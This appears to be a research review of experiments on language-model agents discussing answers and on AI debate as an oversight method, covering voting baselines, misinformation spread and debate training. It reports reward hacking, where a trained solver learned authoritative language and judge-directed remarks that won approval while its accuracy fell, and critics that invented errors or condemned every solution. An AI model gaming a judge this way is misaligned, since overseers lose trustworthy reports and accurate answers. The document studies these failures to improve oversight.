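Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested this procedure on questions like this one. One party venue charges $200 plus $5 a guest for food, and another charges $25 a guest with food included. For how many guests do they cost the same? The answer is 10, but an agent that forgets the food will answer 8. If it reads a solution that includes the food, it can see what it missed. But an agent that correctly answered 10 may change its answer after reading two solutions that give 8.

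Du and colleagues reported that agents that discussed their answers did better than single agents in mathematics, strategic reasoning and factual questions. Researchers have since mostly studied what caused the improvement.

### What the gain should be compared with

Unlike a single agent, a group that discusses a question takes a vote, and its members look at the question more than once and read each other's reasons. Only the last of these is discussion, so a fair test of discussion has to hold the other two constant.

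A majority vote over the agents' initial answers shows how much of the gain comes from voting. A second baseline, *isolated self-correction*, also controls for the extra attempts by having agents revise their own answers as often as in a discussion without seeing anyone else's. All the procedures should use about the same amount of compute, including the compute for reading text between answers.

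Even the way a program picks out the agents' final answers can reverse an experiment's result. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) scored groups of five agents on school mathematics problems twice, once with the extraction method that Du and colleagues had used and once with each agent told to put its final answer in a fixed format.

| | Earlier extraction method | Fixed answer format |
|---|---|---|
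| Single agent | 66.2% | 87.1% |
| Majority vote, no discussion | 67.0% | 94.0% |
| Discussion, two rounds | 75.3% | 88.7% |

Discussion scores eight points higher than the vote with the earlier method of extracting answers, but five points lower with the fixed format. The earlier method sometimes missed a correct answer in an agent's text, so part of discussion's apparent benefit may have come from making answers easier for the program to read.

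### Why discussion might change nothing on average

Choi and colleagues also argue mathematically that voting accounts for nearly all of the gain in accuracy. They represent an agent's belief as positive weights, one for each possible answer, which work like coloured balls in an urn. Suppose each of three agents has an urn with six green balls for the right answer and four red balls for a wrong one. To answer, an agent draws a ball at random and puts it back, so it is right 60 percent of the time. It then reads all three answers, including its own, and adds one ball of the matching colour for each.

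The weights α₁, …, α_K are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of probabilities. The agent draws a set of probabilities from it and then draws an answer using those probabilities. Overall, it gives answer *k* with probability α_k divided by the sum of the weights. Adding one to an answer's weight each time that answer appears is the correct Bayesian update for an agent that treats every answer as an independent draw from the same unknown probabilities.

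If the three agents vote before any discussion, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 21.6 percent, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2 percent, so the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. If they instead read each other's answers and revise their own, there are four possible outcomes.

| Right answers in the first round | Probability | Each urn afterwards | Each agent's new chance of being right |
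|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 9 green, 4 red | 69.2% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 8 green, 5 red | 61.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 7 green, 6 red | 53.8% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 6 green, 7 red | 46.2% |

The figures in the last column, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 60 percent. Some discussions move the agents towards the truth and others away from it, but on average each agent is as accurate as before.

A sequence with this property is called a *martingale*. Its expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its current value. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game, where nobody can predict whether it will go up or down next.

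The proof takes one step. Suppose an agent's weights add up to *S*, and it gives the right answer with probability *p*, so the weight on the right answer is *pS*. It now reads *n* answers. If the agents who wrote them are right with average probability *p*, it expects *np* of the answers to be right. Its expected new belief in the right answer is therefore

(*pS* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*.

The same reasoning applies in every later round, so the agent's expected accuracy never changes.

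Voting after the discussion doesn't help either. The three agents now have identical urns whose contents depend on the same first-round answers, so they are more likely to be wrong together. In this example, a vote after one round is right 64.6 percent of the time, slightly less often than a vote taken before the discussion.

The proof requires that, on average, the agents that an agent reads have the same belief as it does. This holds if all the agents are identical and everyone reads everyone. It can fail if each agent reads only its neighbours, because the agents' beliefs then diverge. If the agents are different models, a single agent's expected accuracy can change. But if everyone reads everyone and all the agents have the same total weight, the group's pooled belief is still a martingale.

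The urn model's most important assumption is that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. A solution that leaves out the cost of food has as much influence as one that includes it. Truth therefore has no advantage in persuasion, much like in the debates where both sides can send the same messages whether a claim is true or false. The result is unsurprising given that assumption, and experiments have to show whether real agents behave this way.

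Choi and colleagues' argument for voting holds only if each agent is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. In that case, the chance that the most common answer is right approaches 100 percent as the number of independent agents grows, even if each agent's chance of being right is well below 50 percent. If a particular wrong answer is more likely than the right one, adding agents makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

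### How well the urn model fits

Choi and colleagues compared discussion with voting on seven benchmarks, including tests of arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. These are the average scores for groups of five identical agents that all read each other's answers.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Discussion, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
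| Discussion, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Majority vote, no discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The vote scored highest with both models, although it used only the five initial answers. For Qwen, its lead came entirely from the arithmetic and school mathematics questions. On the other five benchmarks, a two-round discussion beat the vote by about one point on average. Choi and colleagues also tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and GPT-4 on fewer benchmarks, and found that discussion among agents who all read each other scored within two points of the vote.

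They also tracked the individual agents' average accuracy from round to round, which should stay level under the theory. Qwen's average barely moved on medicine (80.2 percent in both the first and fifth rounds) and rose slightly on common-sense questions. But on formal logic it fell from 49.4 to 40.5 percent, which is hard to reconcile with a martingale. Llama's average on arithmetic rose from 63.4 to 69.8 percent between the first and second rounds.

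This series also seems to leave out the largest change, since round 1 in Choi and colleagues' notation is the first revision after the agents' initial answers. A single Qwen agent got 81.4 percent of the arithmetic questions right, while agents in a group averaged 54.0 percent in round 1. On school mathematics, the figures were 87.1 and 77.4 percent. The urn model can't explain losses this large. It seems to describe discussions about factual knowledge reasonably well, but to predict too high an accuracy for discussions of calculations, at least with small models.

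If the theory is right, discussion needs something that biases revisions towards the truth. Choi and colleagues first tried an ideal version, in which an agent that gives the right answer in any round keeps it from then on. Qwen's average after five rounds rose to 82.9 percent. Nobody could use this rule in practice, because it requires knowing the answers. The rise is also weak evidence about discussion, since even an agent that guessed at random would do better if it could keep its first correct guess.

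Two practical rules use the majority's answer as a stand-in for the truth. Under one, an agent that agrees with the previous round's majority keeps its answer. Under the other, each agent adopts the majority's answer with a probability of 30 percent. After five rounds, average accuracy under these rules was 75.2 and 75.8 percent, four to five points better than ordinary discussion but slightly worse than the 76.9 percent from voting at the start. The rules seem to work mainly by limiting how far discussion lowers accuracy from that of the initial vote.

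### Discussion compared with isolated self-correction

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested whether reading other agents' reasons improves answers more than revising alone. They used teams of ten identical agents. In the discussion condition, each agent revised its answer twice after reading the other nine agents' responses. In the self-correction condition, each agent also revised twice but saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, the agents read solutions to unrelated problems. In all three conditions, the team's answer was the most common final answer among its agents.

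The mathematics problems contained unusually large numbers, and the multiple-choice questions covered subjects such as college physics, formal logic and accounting.

| Questions | Model | Single answer | Discussion | Unrelated solutions | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Mathematics | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
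| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Multiple choice | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

In the first row, agents who never read each other scored slightly higher than agents who discussed the problem, and so did agents who read about different problems. So although the discussion score is more than double the single-answer score, that comparison alone doesn't show that discussion caused the gain. Self-correction was more accurate than discussion in every row, although the two Llama differences are small enough to be due to chance. Discussion also used between two and three and a half times as many tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) as self-correction, mostly because every agent had to read nine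 others.

The worst result for discussion, Ministral's 20.7 percent in mathematics, is probably exaggerated because Bertalanič and Fortuna limited each response to 350 tokens. In multiple-choice pilots with the same limit, Ministral often read other agents' solutions and then ran out of tokens before giving a usable answer. The researchers raised the limit for the multiple-choice questions but not for mathematics.

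### How groups lose right answers

Bertalanič and Fortuna found that when the Qwen teams discussed multiple-choice questions, agents with a right answer abandoned it 12.9 percent of the time, and agents with a wrong answer corrected it 18.9 percent of the time. The researchers describe the discussion as constructive and attribute the teams' poor results to the vote.

However, the two rates apply to groups of different sizes. About 60 percent of the agents' answers were right, so for every hundred answers, the agents lost 0.60 × 12.9 = 7.7 right ones and gained 0.40 × 18.9 = 7.6. The gains and losses almost cancel, as the urn model predicts. The more accurate the agents are to begin with, the more persuasive the truth has to be to keep accuracy level. If 90 percent of answers are right, agents must correct wrong answers at nine times the rate at which they abandon right ones.

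Discussion also makes agents agree more than their accuracy justifies. An average of 90.1 percent of the agents in a Qwen team chose the same answer after discussion, compared with 81.7 percent after self-correction, but the team was right less often than after self-correction. Anyone judging accuracy by agreement would therefore trust the wrong procedure. Agents conform even when they read only a few others. When each agent read two others, it adopted the previous round's most common answer 77.2 percent of the time, compared with 85.5 percent when it read all nine.

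Bertalanič and Fortuna also argue that teams fail to use knowledge their members have, since at least one Qwen agent had the right answer to 74.3 percent of the multiple-choice questions, while the team got 60.7 percent right. This gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because if ten agents guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94 percent of the time, and voting could not identify the right guess.

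Wynn and colleagues found losses in smaller groups too. They tested ten combinations of three agents on three benchmarks and compared the accuracy of their votes before and after two rounds of discussion. Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. Three Mistral-7B agents dropped from 33.6 to 24.4 percent on a general knowledge test, while three GPT-4o mini agents changed by less than one percentage point on every benchmark. Many of the individual differences could be due to chance because each test used samples of only 100 questions, but overall, weaker models tended to lose the most accuracy.

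More recent models may be harder to sway. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), groups of two or three models discussed 50 political and social questions. Some groups used only models from the GPT-5.6 family, and others also included Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. For each reply, the model was instructed to be friendly, neutral or hostile, and it reported how far it agreed with the argument it was answering.

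The tone had a large effect on what the models said. Depending on the group, they reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 percent of friendly replies but only 10 to 19 percent of hostile ones. Their choices changed little, and their final option was the same as their first in 92 to 97 percent of cases. Agreement and disagreement in a discussion may therefore reflect the instructions more than any change of position.

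These questions have no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether the models were right to keep their answers. They might change an answer more often when another model points out a mistake in a calculation. But if they change their answers this rarely on factual questions too, discussion can't make the final vote much more or less accurate, because it will be nearly the same as the first.

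### Groups of different models

Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a group of different models should learn more from discussion. Wynn and colleagues' results for mixed groups give this idea some support. A group of one GPT-4o mini agent and two weaker Llama-3.1-8B agents scored 88.4 percent on school mathematics when they voted without discussion, and 92.8 percent after discussion. On general knowledge, the group's score rose from 65.0 to 68.0 percent. Before discussion, the two weaker agents could outvote the stronger one, and discussion gave it a chance to persuade them.

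GPT-4o mini alone scored 93.2 percent on school mathematics and 82.6 percent on general knowledge. The discussion recovered part of the accuracy lost by giving weaker models a majority, but a user who knew which model was best would have done better to ask only that one. Other mixtures did worse. A group of one Llama agent and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0 to 28.0 percent on general knowledge.

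Choi and colleagues tried to create diversity by giving copies of one model different roles. On medical questions, copies with roles including doctor, psychologist, mathematician and programmer scored 84.2 percent after two rounds of discussion, compared with 82.4 percent with a vote. On school mathematics, copies with a similar mixture of roles scored 80.3 percent with discussion and 93.7 percent with a vote. The gain on medical questions may have been small because a different role doesn't give a model new knowledge.

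A different approach is to control which answers the agents read. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, start from a formula for how much a group can learn from overlapping sources. If *N* estimates are equally reliable and each pair has correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, ten agents are worth only 1.8 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth 5.3.

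In this method, another language model reads all the answers after each round and picks the ones that disagree most with each other and with the majority. Only these answers go on to the next round, in their original wording. The agents also see what the majority chose and how uncertain the model that wrote each answer was, based on the probabilities it gave to its own words. The scores are averages across six benchmarks.

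| Model | Majority vote | Ordinary discussion | Discussion with retained disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4% | 54.3% | 64.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3% | 72.2% | 74.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5% | 68.9% | 71.1% |

The new method was the most accurate on average for all four models, beating the vote by one to six points. The formula doesn't fully explain why, because it assumes that all answers are equally reliable, whereas the filter is designed to pick unusual answers, which may be mistakes.

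The result suggests that the agents pay some attention to reasons. If they only counted answers, hiding copies of the majority's answer would make them less accurate when the majority is usually right. Telling the agents the majority's answer without filtering produced smaller gains for two models and small losses for the other two, so this information alone doesn't explain the improvement. However, the method requires several rounds of answers and an extra model to filter them, while the vote used only the initial answers. A vote that used the same amount of computation might narrow the gap.

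### Agents with different information

Agents can also differ in what they have read. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a misleading passage to none, one, two or all three agents in each group. The agents didn't know that the passage might be false, and none was trying to deceive the others. The questions covered common sense, moral judgement and facts that take several steps to work out.

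A single agent became 12 to 43 percentage points less accurate after reading a false passage about the question. Becker and colleagues measured the effect of discussion by comparing each group with a vote among three separate agents, with the same number having read the passage. This comparison matters because two members can outvote a single misinformed one, which makes the group look robust even without discussion.

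With one misinformed agent, discussion was never significantly better than the vote. On moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models tested, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others. With two or three misinformed agents, discussion was up to 24 points better than the vote. GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B showed these gains on all three kinds of question, but Llama 3.3 did not show them consistently. When no agent had read a false passage, discussion and voting were nearly always indistinguishable.

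This is some of the clearest evidence that truth can have an advantage in a discussion. On common-sense questions, giving one agent a true and relevant passage produced 48 to 81 percent of the gain from giving it to all three. Giving one agent a false passage produced only 25 to 28 percent of the loss from giving it to all three. On factual questions, the difference was smaller, and GLM-4.7-Flash showed none. A plausible reason for the advantage is that true passages fit what the other agents already know. If so, it would shrink on questions they know nothing about.

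Becker and colleagues' comparison doesn't hold the number of attempts constant. The vote used three answers, while agents in a discussion spoke for at least three turns each. Discussion also helped when all three agents had read the same false passage, so none had better information to pass on. Some of the gain may therefore come from reconsidering the question, which each agent could also do alone. A one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable took much less computation than discussion, and recovered up to 18 points when the agents voted after discussion.

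### Competition, consensus and collaboration

In the experiments so far, the agents were only loosely instructed to consider each other's answers. Chen and colleagues, whose result on competitive debate appeared earlier, also compared different instructions. In their competitive protocol, two models defend opposite answers before a judge. In the consensus protocol, they revise their answers until they agree, as in Du and colleagues' work. In the collaborative protocol, they may still disagree, but they are told to add evidence the other has missed, accept correct points and look for weaknesses in their own claims. A judge then reads everything they wrote.

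Chen and colleagues prove that seeking consensus can throw away useful information. Let *M* be everything the debaters say, and let Φ(*M*) be the part on which they end up agreeing. Since Φ(*M*) is only a selection from *M*, it can't contain more information about the truth. An ideal judge who also knows the initial answers *X*₀ therefore has an error rate at least as high with the selection as with the whole discussion:

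*R*(*X*₀, Φ(*M*)) ≥ *R*(*X*₀, *M*).

For example, suppose two engineers inspect a bridge and both notice peeling paint, but only one notices a crack. A report limited to the points they agree on might leave out the crack. The result compares consensus with an ideal judge who reads every disagreement and gives it the right weight, so it doesn't mean that consensus is worse than no discussion.

In the main experiment, the models had to detect mistakes in responses that GPT-4 had written. Chen and colleagues scored them with F2, a measure that combines *precision* (the share of flagged responses that really contain a mistake) with *recall* (the share of mistaken responses that the model flags):

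F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall).

These are the average scores, out of 100, over three tasks and ten runs. The first model in each pair also acts as the judge when the protocol has one.

| Pair | Better model alone | Competition | Consensus | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
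| GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Collaboration had the highest score of the three protocols for every pair, and competition had by far the lowest. Collaboration scored two to three points higher than the better model alone in three of the four rows, but about one and a half points lower when GPT-4o mini was paired with the much weaker Mistral Small. As in Wynn and colleagues' experiment, adding a weak partner can lower the score overall.

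More computation doesn't seem to explain the gain for the two evenly matched models. Chen and colleagues sampled each model repeatedly and took votes, both within each model and across the two. The combined vote levelled off at an F2 score of about 82, even with 28 model calls, while collaboration scored higher with fewer calls. This is one of the few cases in which reading another model's arguments has beaten voting that used at least as many model calls.

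The gain is harder to interpret because it is measured with F2, which gives recall much more weight than precision. A model can therefore score well even if it flags many correct responses. If half of the responses contained mistakes, a model that flagged all of them would score 83 without checking any. F1, which weights precision and recall equally, shows a smaller difference. In a separate single run with GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, the average F1 score was 74.9 for GPT-4o mini alone, 76.1 for consensus and 76.3 for collaboration.

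There is less evidence of a benefit on other tasks. On school mathematics, collaboration between two smaller models was about as accurate as repeated sampling from the better of the two. Collaboration solved six of 30 competition problems with a budget of 16 model calls, compared with four for repeated sampling. With four or eight calls, collaboration solved three.

### Whether a prompt can create an incentive

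Chen and colleagues also prove that collaboration is better than competition in theory. In their collaborative game, each debater's payoff is the amount of information its message adds about the right answer:

*I*(*Y*; *m* | *X*₀, earlier messages),

where *Y* is the right answer and *m* is the message. If the messages do add information, an ideal judge makes fewer errors with them than without them. The conclusion is correct but follows almost directly from the definition, because the debaters get paid for being informative.

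The ranking also depends on which equilibria the proof compares. Chen and colleagues evaluate competition by the equilibrium that is worst for the judge, but evaluate consensus and collaboration by the equilibrium that is best for the judge. A fair comparison would use the same standard for all three.

A more practical problem is that the experiment doesn't reward the debaters. The prompts tell some to collaborate and others to win, but they don't change what either group gains from any message. The experiment therefore compares instructions and can't confirm a theory about incentives. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol relies on prompting, and suggest training debaters on the information they add.

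The instructions did affect what the models wrote. When the two models initially disagreed, an independent rater found that collaborative debates had the largest share of claims supported by the evidence, and competitive debates had the largest share contradicted by it. Competitive debaters often invented requirements or made overconfident claims, while models seeking consensus tended to repeat each other. Competition also made the result depend heavily on the judge. In one comparison, replacing the judge changed the average F2 score by almost 23 points with competition, but by only 0.03 with collaboration.

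Some of this difference may have little to do with cooperation. The collaborative protocol checks that quotations match the source exactly, which gives the judge verifiable evidence. It also skips the debate when the two models start with the same answer, so they can't persuade the judge to reject it. Adding the second rule to competitive debate improved its scores, but they remained below those of collaboration.

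Prompting models to collaborate is reasonable when they are cooperative and miss different things. It offers less protection when a model may have learned to mislead people, which is the case Irving, Christiano and Amodei designed debate for. Such a model could ignore the prompt, and its partner would have no particular incentive to expose it. Training that rewards the information each message adds would change the models' incentives. But calculating that reward requires knowing the right answer, so developers could use it directly only on questions they can already answer.

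## Experiments in which models are trained to win debates

Theorems about debate describe debaters who play as well as possible. A model that has been told to win, but not trained to, may play much worse. It may overlook flaws that it could learn to find, or defend false answers less skilfully than it could learn to. Debates between such models can therefore make debate look less or more effective than it is. They also don't test the use that Irving, Christiano and Amodei had in mind in 2018, which was to train a model through debate and then use its answers without one. Elasky and colleagues, for example, put the value of debate during training outside the scope of their work.

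When models are trained to win debates, researchers can measure how often a model's first answer is right, as well as how often the judge picks the right side. Either measure can improve while the other gets worse.

### How training can miss a truthful equilibrium

In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces many responses, a judge or a program gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model learns to do whatever raises the reward, which may not be what the developers wanted.

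Suppose Alice answers questions and earns a reward of 1 whenever a judge accepts her answer. She is right with probability *a*. As in the minimal debate, let *t* be her chance of winning when her answer is true and *f* her chance when it is false. Her expected reward is

*at* + (1 − *a*)*f* = *f* + *a*(*t* − *f*).

Each extra point of accuracy therefore earns her only *t* − *f* points of reward. If *a* is 70 percent, *t* is 90 percent and *f* is 30 percent, her reward is 72 percent, and one more point of accuracy adds 0.6 points. If she instead learns a writing style that raises *f* to 60 percent, so that more of her wrong answers are accepted, her reward rises by 9 points, as much as 15 more points of accuracy would add. The new style also halves *t* − *f*, which gives her less reason to be right. Researchers call raising reward in this way *reward hacking*.

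An opponent, Bob, earns a reward when the judge rejects Alice's answer, so he has a reason to expose her bad arguments, which lowers *f*. But he gains just as much when the judge rejects a right answer. If he becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects nearly everything, *t* and *f* are both close to zero, and Alice again gains almost nothing by being right.

Training can also stop before it reaches a better strategy. Suppose Bob would win most debates about wrong answers if he named the exact line with the error, but he currently manages this once in 10,000 attempts. If training samples eight critiques per question, one success will appear every 1,250 questions on average. Suppose also that critiques naming the wrong line win less often than vague complaints. Training will then make Bob vaguer, until he perhaps makes the same complaint about every answer, which gives the judge no information,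 as in a babbling equilibrium. This is a *local* equilibrium, because small changes to his strategy wouldn't help him, although a large one would. In a *global* equilibrium, no available strategy would do better.

### Training on stories the judge cannot see

Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported an early success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They wrote that an earlier attempt to train debaters, described in Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023), had not made judges significantly more accurate.

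The questions came from QuALITY, the set of long stories used in several experiments with human judges. The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only the parts they quoted. Both debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and were first trained on transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts. Without that training, it agreed with a consultant 72 percent of the time, even though consultants defended the right answer only half the time.

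The model then improved through *self-play*, meaning debates against copies of itself. At each of one debater's turns, it wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. A speech's score was the judge's average confidence in that debater at the end. For two speeches with scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the researchers trained the model to prefer the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂))).

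If the scores were 0.8 and 0.6, for example, the target was 80 percent. The usual version of this method, *direct preference optimisation*, records only which speech did better, not by how much. The debaters' self-play never used the right answers.

After self-play, the model won 67 percent of its debates against other saved versions of itself, up from 31 percent before. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points on a test of 433 questions, a change very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers trained consultants in the same way. The judge sided with the trained consultants about half the time, up from 36 percent, but became no more accurate.

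Two further versions of consultancy help to explain the difference. These are the judge's accuracies across saved versions of the models.

| Procedure | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's case | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's case separately, with the two scores averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, written independently | 75% |
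| Debate | Both cases together, with replies | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate come from letting the judge compare both cases. At most two come from the debaters' replies to each other and their training against an opponent. This is consistent with the small effect of extra rounds in debates between models that weren't trained to debate.

After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story. The consultant seems to have quoted less, though this trend is uncertain, and 98 percent of the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that debaters have more reason than consultants to quote because an unsupported claim looks weaker next to an opponent's evidence. The debaters' new skills also worked on GPT-4o, a judge they had never trained with. Their win rates with GPT-4o and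 the original judge had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants, who had probably learned more of the original judge's quirks.

The researchers assigned each debater an answer, so the experiment can't show whether a trained model would choose the true one. The experiment also gave debaters more information than the judges had, whereas future judges may struggle mainly because they reason less well than the debaters.

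### Training on mathematics with a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested how debate training affects a model's own answers. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge stayed the same throughout training and could solve about 67 percent of the held-out problems by itself. The larger model started slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

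The researchers compared three formats. In the one-turn format, Alice solves a problem and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct. In the two-turn format, Bob criticises her solution before the judge decides. In the three-turn format, Alice also replies to Bob. One model learned to play both Alice and Bob. The judge gave eight verdicts on each exchange, and Alice's reward was the share in her favour, so if six of the eight favoured her, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure results, except in a fourth condition in which Alice trained directly on them.

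| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, one turn | 72.6% |
| Judge, two turns | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. The two-point gain is small, and the reported 99.9 percent probability that debate was better overstates the certainty of the estimate. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. It also pools three runs of the one-turn format with four of the two-turn format, and only one run used the answer key.

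After the peak in the one-turn format, Alice's accuracy fell while her reward kept rising. In the two-turn format, her accuracy levelled off about 40 percent of the way through training and stayed near its peak. This difference matters more than the peak itself. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method whose accuracy stays near its peak is much safer to use.

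The judge's reliability, measured by the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, also fell steadily in the one-turn format but stayed stable for much longer with a critic. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, meaning that *t* equals *f*.

Without Bob, Alice learned to rely on authoritative language, unjustified shortcuts and remarks aimed at the judge. One such tactic appeared in about 90 percent of her solutions by the time training was 30 percent complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the judge had not changed. These habits seem easier to learn than mathematics. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, the benefits of training with the answer key carried over much less well to new problems, but the ability to win the judge's approval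 still carried over fairly well. They suggest this is because a judge has similar weaknesses on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

Slower learning may explain some of the stability under debate. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers reduced the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a quarter of that used in the one-turn format. Also, only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Reward hacking might therefore have appeared later even if Bob's critiques had been useless. The higher peak is harder to explain this way, but the study doesn't establish exactly how debate produced it.

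### When the extra rebuttal helped

In preliminary experiments with the ordinary judge, letting Alice reply to Bob gave no advantage over the two-turn format, because the judge already performed well without the reply.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so it had little chance of solving the problems itself and had to rely more on the debaters. With each added turn, from one to three, this judge stayed reliable for longer and Alice was more accurate. When the debate included a rebuttal, training with the weakened judge produced almost the same accuracy as two-turn training with the ordinary judge.

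The weakened judge was less reliable from the start, but with rebuttals its reliability declined about as fast as the ordinary judge's did without them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may affect final accuracy more than the starting level does. In the earlier formula, even a small gap between *t* and *f* rewards correct answers, as long as training doesn't close it.

The rebuttals were disappointing. Alice answered Bob in emphatic, accusatory language, and Bob often invented errors or misquoted her. Even so, the judge paid more attention to mathematical details than in the other two formats.

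### What the critic learned

The standard prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions and to criticise only errors that changed the answer. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. A second prompt, which told him to attack Alice's solution as strongly as possible, produced the same behaviour. The reward had overridden the instructions, which supports the earlier doubt about whether a prompt to collaborate can create an incentive to collaborate.

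When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she did so at first, but training with the reward brought her accuracy to about its usual peak. With the weakened judge, her accuracy still recovered when Bob was also told to mislead, although the judge became less reliable. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test because a model that learned to deceive during training may be harder to change than one following a prompt.

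Some of Bob's criticisms identified real gaps in Alice's reasoning, while others quibbled over the wording of the problem or relied on emphasis. At first, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post that shares its title with the paper, report that accuracy collapsed as a result. The researchers then limited his critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think Bob has an advantage because he can tailor his critique to Alice's solution, while she has to write a solution that will survive anything he says. The word limit offsets this advantage, but may also prevent him from explaining a subtle error properly.

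They don't object to Bob lying in itself. Only Alice's first answer is used after training, so his job is to test it as hard as he can. But this justifies his lying only if his attacks succeed more often against wrong answers than against right ones.

In a smaller 2026 experiment, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters debated mathematics before a Llama judge with 8 billion. The proposer's answers became more accurate during training, and improved more than they did without a critic. But the critic learned to condemn every solution, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. Answers can improve even with such a judge, because a correct answer can still be more likely to be accepted than a wrong one when the judge rejects most of both. Each format was run only once.

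It is less clear whether the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, critics that didn't learn produced results similar to or worse than the one-turn format. Another 2026 experiment imitated training by sampling many responses and choosing among them by the judge's scores. On code, visual puzzles and formal proofs, improving both sides worked about as well as improving the proposer against a fixed critic. The two experiments used different tasks and methods, so neither settles the question.

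Bob also improved only slowly when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. In a separate test that based his reward on the answer key, he learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones fairly well. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to give him a clear signal, or his arguments may have changed them too rarely.

Mathematics may be a harder test of debate than it appears, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound. Even if Bob found a bad step, the answer might still be correct, and the judge might have to solve the problem again to find out. In other respects mathematics is easier, since a judge may find it harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive nonsense when a question has no exact answer.

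### Training a prover and an estimator

Neither of these training methods used prover-estimator debate, the protocol with a theorem about avoiding obfuscated arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models to play it. The prover broke claims about QuALITY stories into subclaims for the estimator to rate. A stronger AI model then checked the last subclaim they reached, taking the majority verdict from several checks.

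Both players started as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and trained for up to 100 iterations. The estimator learned after every iteration to match its probabilities to the checker's verdicts, as measured by the Brier score. The prover learned after every fifth iteration, or up to about 20 times. It earned a higher reward when it exposed the estimator's mistakes and when its subclaims led to correct answers.

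Neither player improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, its Brier score swung widely, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly negative. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the largest one took four days to train for 120 iterations. In one transcript, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave all of them probabilities close to 50 percent.

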